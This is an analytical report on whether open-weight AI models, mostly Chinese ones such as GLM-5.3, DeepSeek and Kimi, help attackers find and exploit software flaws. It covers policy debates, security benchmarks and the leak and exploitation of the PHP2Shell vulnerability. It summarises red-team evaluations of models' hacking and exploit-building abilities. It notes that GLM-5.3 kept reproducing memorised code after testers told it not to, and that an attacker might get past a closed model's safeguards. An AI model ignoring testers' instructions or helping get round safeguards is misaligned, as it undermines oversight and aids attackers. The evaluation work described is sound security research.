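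Opposition came quickly. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to promote the open letter. According to PPC Land, 77 organisations signed it. Google and OpenAI joined, although both sell mostly closed models. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, who openly supports limits on chip exports and action against distillation.

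Most of these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more organisations run their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic would face less competition under a ban. But a company can have a commercial reason for making a sound argument, and OpenAI signed a letter in favour of its own competitors. Forlini (2026) suggests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI may have feared giving the government power over which models a company can offer. That fear would be understandable, since officials had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release.

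The administration backed away from a ban. In August it completed a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release, but it covered only closed models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Officials told AI companies that they might extend the scheme, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. A commentary in Tech Policy Press called a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argued that their developers should still have to reduce the risks.

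In November, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb is one such company, as its customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Two days later, the Republican chairmen of the two House committees published 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to build an American open-weight alternative, Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

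At the start of December, the United States still had no general ban on open-weight models, Chinese or otherwise. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to these models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### What a restriction could achieve

Since no restriction can recall the copies attackers already have, most of the measures under discussion would reach them only indirectly:

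| Measure | Whom it would bind | Likely effect on attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by American businesses | Companies that obey American law | None |
| Public disclosure | American companies that use Chinese models | None |
| Limits on hosting | American cloud companies | They would have to rent elsewhere or run the model themselves |
| Entity List | Companies exporting to the Chinese maker | None on existing copies; less access to American technology might slow the next model |
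| Testing before release | Developers who take part | Might keep a dangerous future model from becoming public |

In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei made the same point about a ban on business use. He considers open-weight models potentially riskier than closed ones, wherever they come from, but wrote that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would stop American defenders from using the models, while attackers would still have them.

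Limits on hosting would help a little more. Epoch AI's researchers rented GLM-5.3 from hosting companies for their Firefox tests, and an attacker with few skills would probably do the same. If American hosts dropped the model, that attacker would have to find a foreign host or run it on a rented machine, which would inconvenience an amateur but not an intelligence agency.

The Commerce Department put Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2, on the Entity List in January 2025, but Hugging Face, a New York company, could still run the model in July 2026. The list restricts what American companies send to Zhipu, not their downloads of files it has already published. This case contradicts a source who told Axios that listing a Chinese lab would "effectively cut off" American access to its models.

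Attackers also have other models to choose from. Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in October, and Amazon released Ergo, also with downloadable weights, on 1 December. A rule aimed only at Chinese models would leave both available. A rule against all open weights could bind Amazon but not Mistral, which is based in Paris, and it would prevent American companies from building the alternative that the House chairmen want. But defenders could also switch to these models, so a ban on Chinese ones would hurt them less. How much they would lose depends on how good the substitutes are at security work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American government assessment that Zhipu's newest model was better at hacking than any other open-weight model released up to then.

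The committee's main worry is dependence. It compares Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. Keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems could reduce the risk of dependence even if it did nothing to stop attackers. But without an exception for emergencies, such a rule might also prevent a power company from investigating a break-in the way Hugging Face did.

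The supply of Chinese models could also shrink without any action by Washington. The committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Defenders would keep the copies they had, but these would gradually fall behind the models attackers could get.

### Whether the benefit outweighs the harm

Amodei also disputed the letter's claim about defence, saying he thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders. One successful investigation can't settle this. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would presumably have finished the analysis more slowly or found another model that accepted the log, so the open model saved time but wasn't responsible for the whole defence.

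Cases of misuse need the same caution. The House committee cites public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, using a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker might also have succeeded with another tool.

A fair comparison would cover both how often attacks succeed and how much damage each one does. If open models helped victims cut the average damage by 20 per cent, a 25 per cent rise in successful attacks would cancel the benefit, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Hugging Face's experience is evidence only about the average damage, and it is a single case.

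Researchers could measure fairly well how much open models help defenders. They could give teams of investigators the logs of past break-ins and randomly assign each team an open model, a closed model with approved access, or no model. They could compare how long the teams took and how many stolen passwords they missed. In a similar trial, maintainers could try to find and repair flaws in old code.

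It is harder to measure how much open models help attackers, because investigators seldom learn which model an intruder used. Tests on specially built systems could show how much an open model helps people with little skill, but not how many of them would attack anyone. Counting break-ins before and after a major release would be more realistic. For GLM-5.3, though, the count would run into October, when attackers could also exploit the newly published PHP and Brotli flaws.

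The answer could also change from one model to the next. A model that is good at reading logs but poor at writing exploits helps mostly defenders, and its successor may be good at both.

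## How close open-weight models are to finding such a flaw

Calif found PHP's out-of-memory flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale in July 2026, so that model is a rough standard for judging open-weight models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks after Calif started its audit. GLM-5.3 does about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol when a test points it towards a known flaw, but it is much worse at building working exploits. The best open-weight models still find far fewer flaws than the best closed ones when they have to search a large program without hints.

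### Four tasks of rising difficulty

A claim that a model "can find vulnerabilities" may refer to any of four tasks:

1. Someone shows the model a short piece of code and asks what is wrong with it.
2. The model receives a whole program, perhaps thousands of files, and has to work out where to look.
3. The model has to tell real flaws from harmless code that looks dangerous.
4. The model has to write an exploit that works on a real machine.

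A model that recognises a flaw in a piece of code picked out for it may still be unable to find one unaided, because whoever chose the code has already done the search. If a test contains only flawed code, a model that called everything dangerous would get full marks, even if it couldn't tell flawed code from safe code. A model may also explain correctly why a piece of code is unsafe without being able to build an exploit for it.

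Headlines often omit these differences. In June, SecureWorld's *Alert* announced that GLM-5.2 had "matched Mythos on bug-finding", but the article refers to targeted detection tasks. CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on known flaws, causes similar confusion. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes it as a test of finding and verifying flaws. But *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a test of reproducing flaws, because a report or patch points the model to the flaw.

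Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports CyberGym scores of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.3, Kimi K3 80.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max 78.5. These scores are too close to distinguish the models, which is why Anthropic has stopped using the test.

### Flaws in code that someone has picked out

The best-known test of this kind came from AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic presented two old flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. AISLE then gave the relevant code to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, as Fort describes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

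All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler, and only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave the full explanation. Moonshot's Kimi K2 gave most of it. DeepSeek R1 dismissed a crucial step, and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

The models had a lot of help. In the FreeBSD test, they received the one function that contained the flaw, an explanation of where its data came from and a request to assess its security. Mythos had found that function in an entire operating system. Fort acknowledged that his tests didn't show open models finding and exploiting such a flaw by themselves. He argued that a good system around a cheap model could narrow the search. That is plausible, but AISLE's test began after the search had been narrowed.

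In July, AISLE ran a larger test that gave the models less help. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) used 95 flaws that AISLE's own AI system had found in eight open-source projects. For each flaw, the models were told which files to examine (one to seven, with a median total of 911 lines) but not what was wrong. Each model made four attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash found 62 flaws and Qwen 3.6 found 50. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small closed model, found the most, 65. No frontier models were tested in the search, so these scores don't show how far open models trail them.

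A typical model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript code, 63 per cent in PHP and only 31 per cent in C. The PHP flaws were in applications such as a medical records system. PHP's own core and Google's Brotli decoder are written in C, so the C figure is more relevant to October's flaws.

A model may also remember a published flaw instead of finding it. Simecek and colleagues couldn't rule this out, because all 95 flaws were public. This is a concern with GLM-5.3, which repeatedly reproduced code from memory in tests by the security firm Irregular after the testers had told it not to (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

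### Searching a whole program without hints

The most useful test for this question is DeepBinary, which Kim and colleagues published in November. Each model received 12 Windows components, one at a time, with tools for taking compiled code apart and a test machine. The models had no internet access and no hints about where to look or what kind of flaw to expect. They had to write a program that crashed Windows and explain the cause of the crash. An automated judge then reran each program on fresh machines and discarded duplicates.

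Every model could write up to three million tokens (fragments of text, typically shorter than a word) per component. The main results were:

| Model | Weights | Reports | Distinct flaws | Share of reports that counted | AI cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Closed | 138 | 116 | 84% | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 65 | 56 | 86% | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | 42 | 25 | 60% | $165 |
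| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 24 | 19 | 79% | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32 | 15 | 47% | $165 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 26 | 13 | 50% | $386 |

The three open models each found 11 to 16 per cent as many flaws as GPT-6 Sol. GLM-5.3 came last of the six models, although it has the highest CyberGym score on Z.ai's card. This is good evidence that reproducing a known flaw and finding an unknown one are different skills.

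GLM-5.3 often looked in the right place without recognising the flaw. The flaws confirmed across all the models were in 154 functions. GLM-5.3 opened at least 113 of these but reported flaws in only 13. AISLE's small models had done much better when someone gave them a single function and asked about it. In a long search, a model sees thousands of functions and has to choose which ones to investigate with an experiment.

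More time helped the best model most. GPT-6 Sol found 43 of its 116 flaws in the last third of its allowance. DeepSeek found ten, seven and two in successive thirds, so letting its search run longer would probably have added little. Starting a new search might help more, because in HoF-Bench a single attempt recovered on average only 68 per cent of what a model found in four attempts.

The low price of open-weight models makes repeated attempts attractive. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 attempts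 would be about 51 per cent (1 − 0.99⁷¹). But real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misses a flaw once is more likely to miss it again, and more attempts don't help if the model lacks the necessary skill.

DeepBinary may understate what open models could do with PHP, because compiled code is harder to read than source code, and anyone can download the source code of PHP, Brotli and OpenJDK. Kim and colleagues also ran the open models inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the models might do better in another harness.

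But the open models did find flaws that they couldn't have learned about from a published fix. Together they made 47 finds, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. Kim and colleagues calculated that at most 27 of the 248 finds by all the models could reflect a fix that was already public. Even if all 27 were by open models, that would leave 20 open-model finds that couldn't. Two of DeepSeek's finds were in the part of Windows that handles web requests.

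These flaws are not necessarily like PHP2Shell, because the test required only a crash, and three quarters of the finds were in components that read disks and disk images, where a victim typically has to open a file or plug in a drive. Irregular's tests on real targets required more than a crash. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution. Irregular's earlier *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the same pattern in GLM-5.2, which was strongest on short, well-defined tasks.

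### Telling real flaws from false alarms

A model that finds real flaws may still be of little use if it also reports many false ones. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested closed models on both flawed and safe code. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91 per cent of the flaws but flagged 36 per cent of the safe samples. Among the leading general models, the false-alarm rate ranged from 15 to 46 per cent.

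About half of the code in that test was flawed, but nearly all of the code in a real program is safe, so the same error rate would make a much larger share of the warnings false. Suppose 10 of a program's 1,000 functions contain a flaw. A model with Opus 4.7's rates would catch about 9 of them and raise about 357 false alarms, so only 2.5 per cent of its warnings would be right.

Some open models have shown the same weakness. After AISLE published its April test, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. AISLE then gave that code to six of the models it had tested, three times each. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time, and Qwen3 32B did so once. Their perfect scores on the flawed version were therefore weaker evidence that they could recognize the flaw than they had seemed.

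Newer models can run experiments to check whether a suspected flaw is real, and DeepBinary required them to. Among the open models, the share of reports that were valid ranged from 47 per cent for Kimi K3 to 79 per cent for DeepSeek. But 10 of Kimi's 16 rejected reports failed because its test programs took too long to build, not because it was wrong about the code.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that a cheap model may raise the total cost of a search if people have to examine more worthless reports. Open models' poor judgement therefore limits attackers less than maintainers. A maintainer has to take every plausible report seriously, while an attacker can automatically discard everything that doesn't crash a test machine and needs only one flaw that works.

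### Building a working exploit

A crash shows that something is wrong, but to take over a machine, an attacker must control what happens next. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview was its ability to develop a flaw into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them.

AISLE's April test didn't measure this. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE asked its models to explain how an exploit might work, but not to build one and try it. Fort accepted that Mythos had taken a creative step that his models didn't reproduce.

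Two newer tests require working programs. ExploitGym has 869 tasks based on known flaws, and ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In both, the tester supplies the flaw, so neither measures searching. Z.ai's model card gives these results:

| Model | Weights | CyberGym | ExploitGym tasks solved in six hours | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2% | 39 | 24.4% |
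| Kimi K3 | Open | 80.0% | 70 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5% | 130 | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 293 | 76.5% |

The near-tie on CyberGym disappears on ExploitGym, where GLM-5.3 solved fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. Qwen3.8-Max, six points behind GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, solved just 26. Z.ai's figures are credible, even though it has an interest in making its own model look good. Its ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body.

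ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress, so its scores are easy to misread. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent but didn't reach full control of the program on any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models reached it on 20, on average. GLM-5.3's score of 54 per cent therefore doesn't mean it built complete exploits for half the flaws.

GLM-5.3 can build some complete exploits, however. Anthropic found that it produced working ones in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. That was April's model, which Anthropic had since replaced with Mythos 5 (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to a report in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Epoch AI's Firefox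 exploit is further evidence, although the model started from a public security fix, so it didn't have to find the flaw.

Long attacks remain difficult for open-weight models. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the scenarios weren't identical. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders, so completing the attack is only weak evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

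### The lag in months

Government testers express the gap as a capability lag. They look for the earlier closed model whose results the open model matches, then count the months between the two release dates. For Chinese models released in 2026, they have reported:

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | AISI's short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
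| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI's tests of general ability | Not specific to security | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | Short tasks (AISI) and overall security skills (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | AISI's simulated company network | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August | CAISI's security tests | Leading American systems | About 4 months |

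The figures for short tasks come from 70 exercises of varying difficulty, with five attempts at each. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) found the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2's security skills using its own tests. CAISI's (2026) eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro also covers other subjects, so it doesn't contradict AISI's figure of five months.

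On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind than AISI's upper limit of seven months. It did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been a frontier model for security work. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. But finding and exploiting a flaw like PHP2Shell is a long task, so the larger gap may be more relevant. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark shares Lambert's doubt about how well open models generalise. Clark has a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with the makers of open models, but DeepBinary fits his view.

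A model that is a few months behind the frontier can be much less capable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of security tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model *L* months behind can complete tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/4.7), which is 1.8 for four months and 2.8 for seven. If a frontier model could complete a task that takes an expert ten hours, an open-weight model four months behind could complete one that takes about five and a half hours, and a model seven months behind could complete one that takes about three and a half. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, so the difference may now be larger.

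Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available by the end of July. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an equally capable open model would arrive roughly between the end of November 2026 and the end of February 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of April. Developers may also deliberately weaken their models' hacking abilities, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

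### Distillation

One explanation for the short lag is distillation, which the White House had accused Moonshot of using. A developer sends a strong model many questions or tasks, records its answers and perhaps the steps it took, then trains a second model to produce similar output. The developer still needs computers and skilled staff, but avoids much of the work of discovering what good answers look like.

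In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese AI companies of systematically extracting capabilities from frontier AI models, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. According to The Next Web, the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and described the extraction as "industrial-scale". In November, the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress depended on abilities taken from American models.

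Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with Americans in July, Reuters reported in November. American companies do use it too, often to make smaller versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competitors, and the Chinese defence doesn't address that restriction.

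Sources disagree about how much distillation shortens the lag. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking distillation, but this would help less if distillation is only one of several factors.

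Distillation might also copy some skills better than others. A developer can record only what the stronger model will produce, and American companies block much of the work involved in building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that this is why Kimi K3 recognises flaws well but exploits them badly. Another explanation is that exploiting flaws is harder, and every weaker model struggles with it.

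Other results are hard to explain by distillation alone. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a test of finding and exploiting flaws that the testers already knew about. GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6, the model its maker had allegedly distilled. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, although Anthropic had never offered that model to the public. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, that every improvement came from further training, and that security skills grew faster than it had expected. That training could have included answers from other American models, so Z.ai's account doesn't rule out distillation. But a model that practices with automatic feedback can learn to do things that the model it was distilled from couldn't, so blocking distillation would probably slow Chinese developers without stopping them.

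### What skilled people contribute

Calif calls its finds joint work by people and AI, so they are hard to compare with tests of a model alone. In the PHP audit, Calif's staff used Esser's knowledge to decide what to look for. Such guidance makes the task less like searching a whole program and more like recognising a flaw in a few marked files, which open models do much better. An expert using GLM-5.3 might well have noticed the out-of-memory fault.

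Proving that the flaw was dangerous took a working exploit, which PHP's own developers had never managed to write. Exploit writing is also where GLM-5.3 trails GPT-5.6 Sol the most. A very good exploit writer might make up the difference, but few attackers are that good.

Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, but people were involved in that work too. noze's *GLM-5.3* counted 2,436 finds in the public register in August, of which only 53 had been disclosed. The Chinese security company Clouditera had submitted 1,364 of them, or 56 per cent, and laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities had submitted another 537. The register doesn't show how much these teams guided the models, or whether the models would have found anything without them. Outsiders also can't check how serious the flaws are, because nearly all the details are still secret.

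DeepBinary suggests that the need for human direction is falling, at least at the frontier. GPT-6 Sol found its 116 flaws without an expert choosing which functions to read, but people still supplied the tools. Under a smaller allowance, the model found 67 per cent fewer flaws when the testers removed the server that translated compiled code into readable form. This supports the argument that a good harness can make up for a weaker model, though the user needs the skill to set it up.

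### A test that would settle the question

October's flaws offer an unusually good test of whether open-weight models can find such a flaw. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and developers fixed PHP on 21 October, so the version announced in August can't have learned the answer from the published fix. Researchers could cut off that version's internet access, give it the PHP source code from before the fix, and ask it to find any flaw that lets a stranger run commands on the server. Java4Shell would also work, since Calif published it in November. Brotli would be a weaker test, because its corrected code had been public since February.

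The people running the test would know the answer, so they would have to avoid giving it away. They could use the same instructions for several programs, including some with no known serious flaw, and let the model choose which files to examine. They would need to publish every attempt and every false alarm. A result would count only if the model produced an exploit that worked on an ordinary installation, and someone who didn't know which model had written it confirmed that it worked.

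One success in many attempts would show that GLM-5.3 could find such a flaw by itself. The success rate and the cost would show whether an attacker could rely on it. A second version of the test, in which an experienced researcher gave GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same amount of help, would be a fairer comparison with what Calif did.

Repeated failure would be weaker evidence, because a better harness might change the result, and a model that misses PHP2Shell might find a different flaw that nobody has thought to test for. The most convincing success would be finding a previously unknown flaw of similar severity, confirmed by the maintainers, with a complete record of what the model did and what people told it. None of the published tests of GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek or Qwen has produced such a result.

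## From find to repair: rediscovery, leaks and patching

A defender who finds a flaw first gains only time. Before owners install a fix, attackers may find the flaw themselves, hear about it through a leak, or work it out from the published repair. The capability lag of open-weight models protects mainly against attackers who have to find the flaw unaided, because someone who has heard where to look or has read the repair can manage with a weaker model.

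### Three finders in under a month

Calif found the first bug on 1 August, and PHP released the fixes 81 days later. PHP's developers heard nothing for the first ten days. Calif says the first bug was enough to take over WordPress, but "the first bug isn't usually the best one", so its researchers kept looking and found two more reliable routes. They probably spent part of the ten days on this. Choosing a repair, building it and preparing the release took the other 71 days.

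Others found the same flaw before it was fixed. OpenAI reported it ten days after Calif found it, and Wiz, according to press accounts, found it 18 days after Calif did. The date of Wiz's report is firmer, and the PHP Foundation's chronology lists it as 24 August, 58 days before the fix.

Calif's researchers hadn't expected to find anything critical, because they believed every AI lab had already searched PHP thoroughly with its own models. Yet three organisations reported the old fault within two weeks. So finders arrive together, rather than at a steady rate, once a good enough model is available and someone has a productive idea. Attackers can have both the model and the idea.

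An 18-day gap allows a rough estimate of the chance that attackers find the flaw before it is fixed. Suppose a team as good as Wiz, with the same tools, has the same chance of finding the flaw each day and needs 18 days on average. The probability that it would find the flaw in the 81 days before the fix is 1 − e^(−81/18), or about 99 per cent. If all attackers together search only a tenth as hard, they need 180 days on average, and the chance that at least one of them finds the flaw before the fix is 1 − e^(−81/180), or about 36 per cent.

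The one-tenth figure is a guess, and 18 days is a single gap, not an average. Wiz may have started its search long before Calif's find, or only that week. PHP is also an unusually attractive target, so more people search it than search an obscure library. But attackers have the same reason to choose it. The calculation also assumes that attackers' tools are as good as Wiz's. Both Calif and Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale, so an attacker who got past its safeguards could have become the fourth finder. An attacker limited to GLM-5.3 would probably have needed much longer.

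Rediscovery reduces the value of keeping a flaw secret, including for anyone hoarding it for later use. If an intelligence agency had been saving the PHP flaw, the flaw would have lost most of its value to the agency on 21 October.

### How the secret got out

The finders, PHP's developers and their partners had agreed to an embargo, under which nobody would publish anything before 11 a.m. in New York (15:00 UTC) on Thursday 22 October. The two CVE numbers began circulating online that Tuesday, about 48 hours early.

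Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the first public mention to a post on the forum Hacker News. The poster cited a "reliable source" for an announcement about two PHP flaws with a score of 10.0. The post soon disappeared, but people had already copied it to X and Mastodon. Another post on X added the CVE numbers and the claim that every version since PHP 5 was vulnerable. Later that day the security firm watchTowr, which knew of the embargo, confirmed that the flaws were real.

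Accounts of who was to blame differ. The PHP Foundation accused Chainguard, a company that supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). The forum user later came forward and, in Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, denied knowing about any restrictions and admitted that the post had "clearly backfired in a pretty wild fashion". Both accounts may be true, since an embargo doesn't bind an outsider who hears about the flaw from someone who agreed to keep it secret.

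Attackers reacted within hours. The security company OffSeq runs honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers send them. According to OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the first request that looked like an attempt to exploit the flaws arrived at 21:57 UTC on the Tuesday, seven hours after the CVE numbers began circulating and about 16 hours before the fix.

An attacker could plausibly have used AI to rebuild the attack from the leaked hints. Tzadik and colleagues used frontier models to adapt working exploits to several applications in only hours, though they already understood the flaw. But honeypot records don't show how a sender prepared a request, and some of these early requests may have been guesses that would never have worked.

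Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October, three days before the forum post, so the leak can't explain every attempt. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) treats the 17 October attempt as the start of the attacks. The sender may have found the flaw independently, heard about it from someone covered by the embargo, or been a defender testing a filter on the open internet. If an attacker found the flaw independently, 77 days after Calif did, this would be the best evidence so far that attackers can rediscover it.

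In response, PHP's developers brought the release forward by about 25 hours. Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the PHP Foundation only in September, published the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026). The repair was nearly ready, so losing a day affected it less than it affected the hosting companies and security teams that had planned their work around Thursday.

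### Sites that closed

Some website owners didn't wait for the fix. Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the Wednesday, and linked to a notice from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, as did the forums that had acted on PHP's advance notice.

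On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been a real emergency or whether the security industry had overreacted. The answer depends partly on what a break-in would have cost each site. A shop that earns the same amount every day loses 1/365 of its annual takings by closing for a day. If a break-in would cost it a month's takings, closing is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day exceeds 12/365, or about 3.3 per cent. For an organisation that would lose the equivalent of two years' takings, the threshold is about 0.14 per cent.

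With hindsight, the risk to an ordinary shop was almost certainly well below 3 per cent, since the known victims number in the dozens and millions of addresses run PHP. But on the Tuesday evening, owners knew that strangers might be able to take over their servers, that the flaw was no longer secret and that no fix existed. A ministry with citizens' records had good reason to close its site for a day, though a small blog with a recent backup had much less.

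The low number of victims is also weak evidence that people overreacted, because the response prevented some attacks. Security companies had written filters in advance, and many owners installed the fix quickly. One of them, the security company CrowdSec, had a filter running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the release. At 10:37 UTC on the Wednesday, the filter blocked a request aimed at one of the flaws, almost three hours before the CVE records appeared.

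### From attempts to break-ins

News reports from the following two weeks seem to contradict one another, mostly because they count different things. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, put the number of attempts in the millions by 22 October. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending such requests by the night of 25 October, 17 of them before the CVE records came out. One address can send many requests. A single source sent 269 to OffSeq's small set of decoys, which recorded only nine sources in the first two days.

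CrowdSec's figures also show that the number of new attacking addresses per day fell and then levelled off. About 130 appeared each day from Friday to Sunday, so roughly 800 of the 1,187 must have appeared on the Wednesday and Thursday. When attackers have an exploit that works on most servers, they usually automate it, and the number of new sources rises as hijacked machines start attacking others. CrowdSec's explanation for the drop was that no public exploit yet worked reliably on a standard PHP installation.

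On 23 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that operators of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had joined other attackers in trying to exploit the flaw. The security firm VulnCheck had also shown that an exploit could get past one of the operating system's main protections, but nobody had yet confirmed a successful break-in.

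By 26 October, the only confirmed successful attacks were against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The report that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls came two days later. The two reports are compatible because investigators may need days to confirm a break-in, so the firewalls may already have been compromised by 26 October. CrowdSec's network was also poorly suited to detecting an attack on 24 chosen firewalls, since it is better at noticing attackers who target everyone.

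The title of Ferreira's 4 November article said that a new exploit combining PHP2Shell with another flaw "ravages servers". The known combination of this kind is the one the hackers used on the firewalls, and 24 machines are hardly enough to justify the word "ravages". Five days earlier, Whittaker had judged that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, which fits the evidence better. The firewall attacks are still the best-documented real break-ins using PHP2Shell. Others have probably gone unnoticed or unannounced, since an intruder who only read passwords from a server's memory may have left little trace.

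### How many servers have the fix

InfoQ describes operators who spent the Wednesday working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package for the fix, and how to tell whether it had arrived. A company with one website could answer these questions in minutes, but one with hundreds of machines, some with PHP inside a product bought from someone else, might need weeks.

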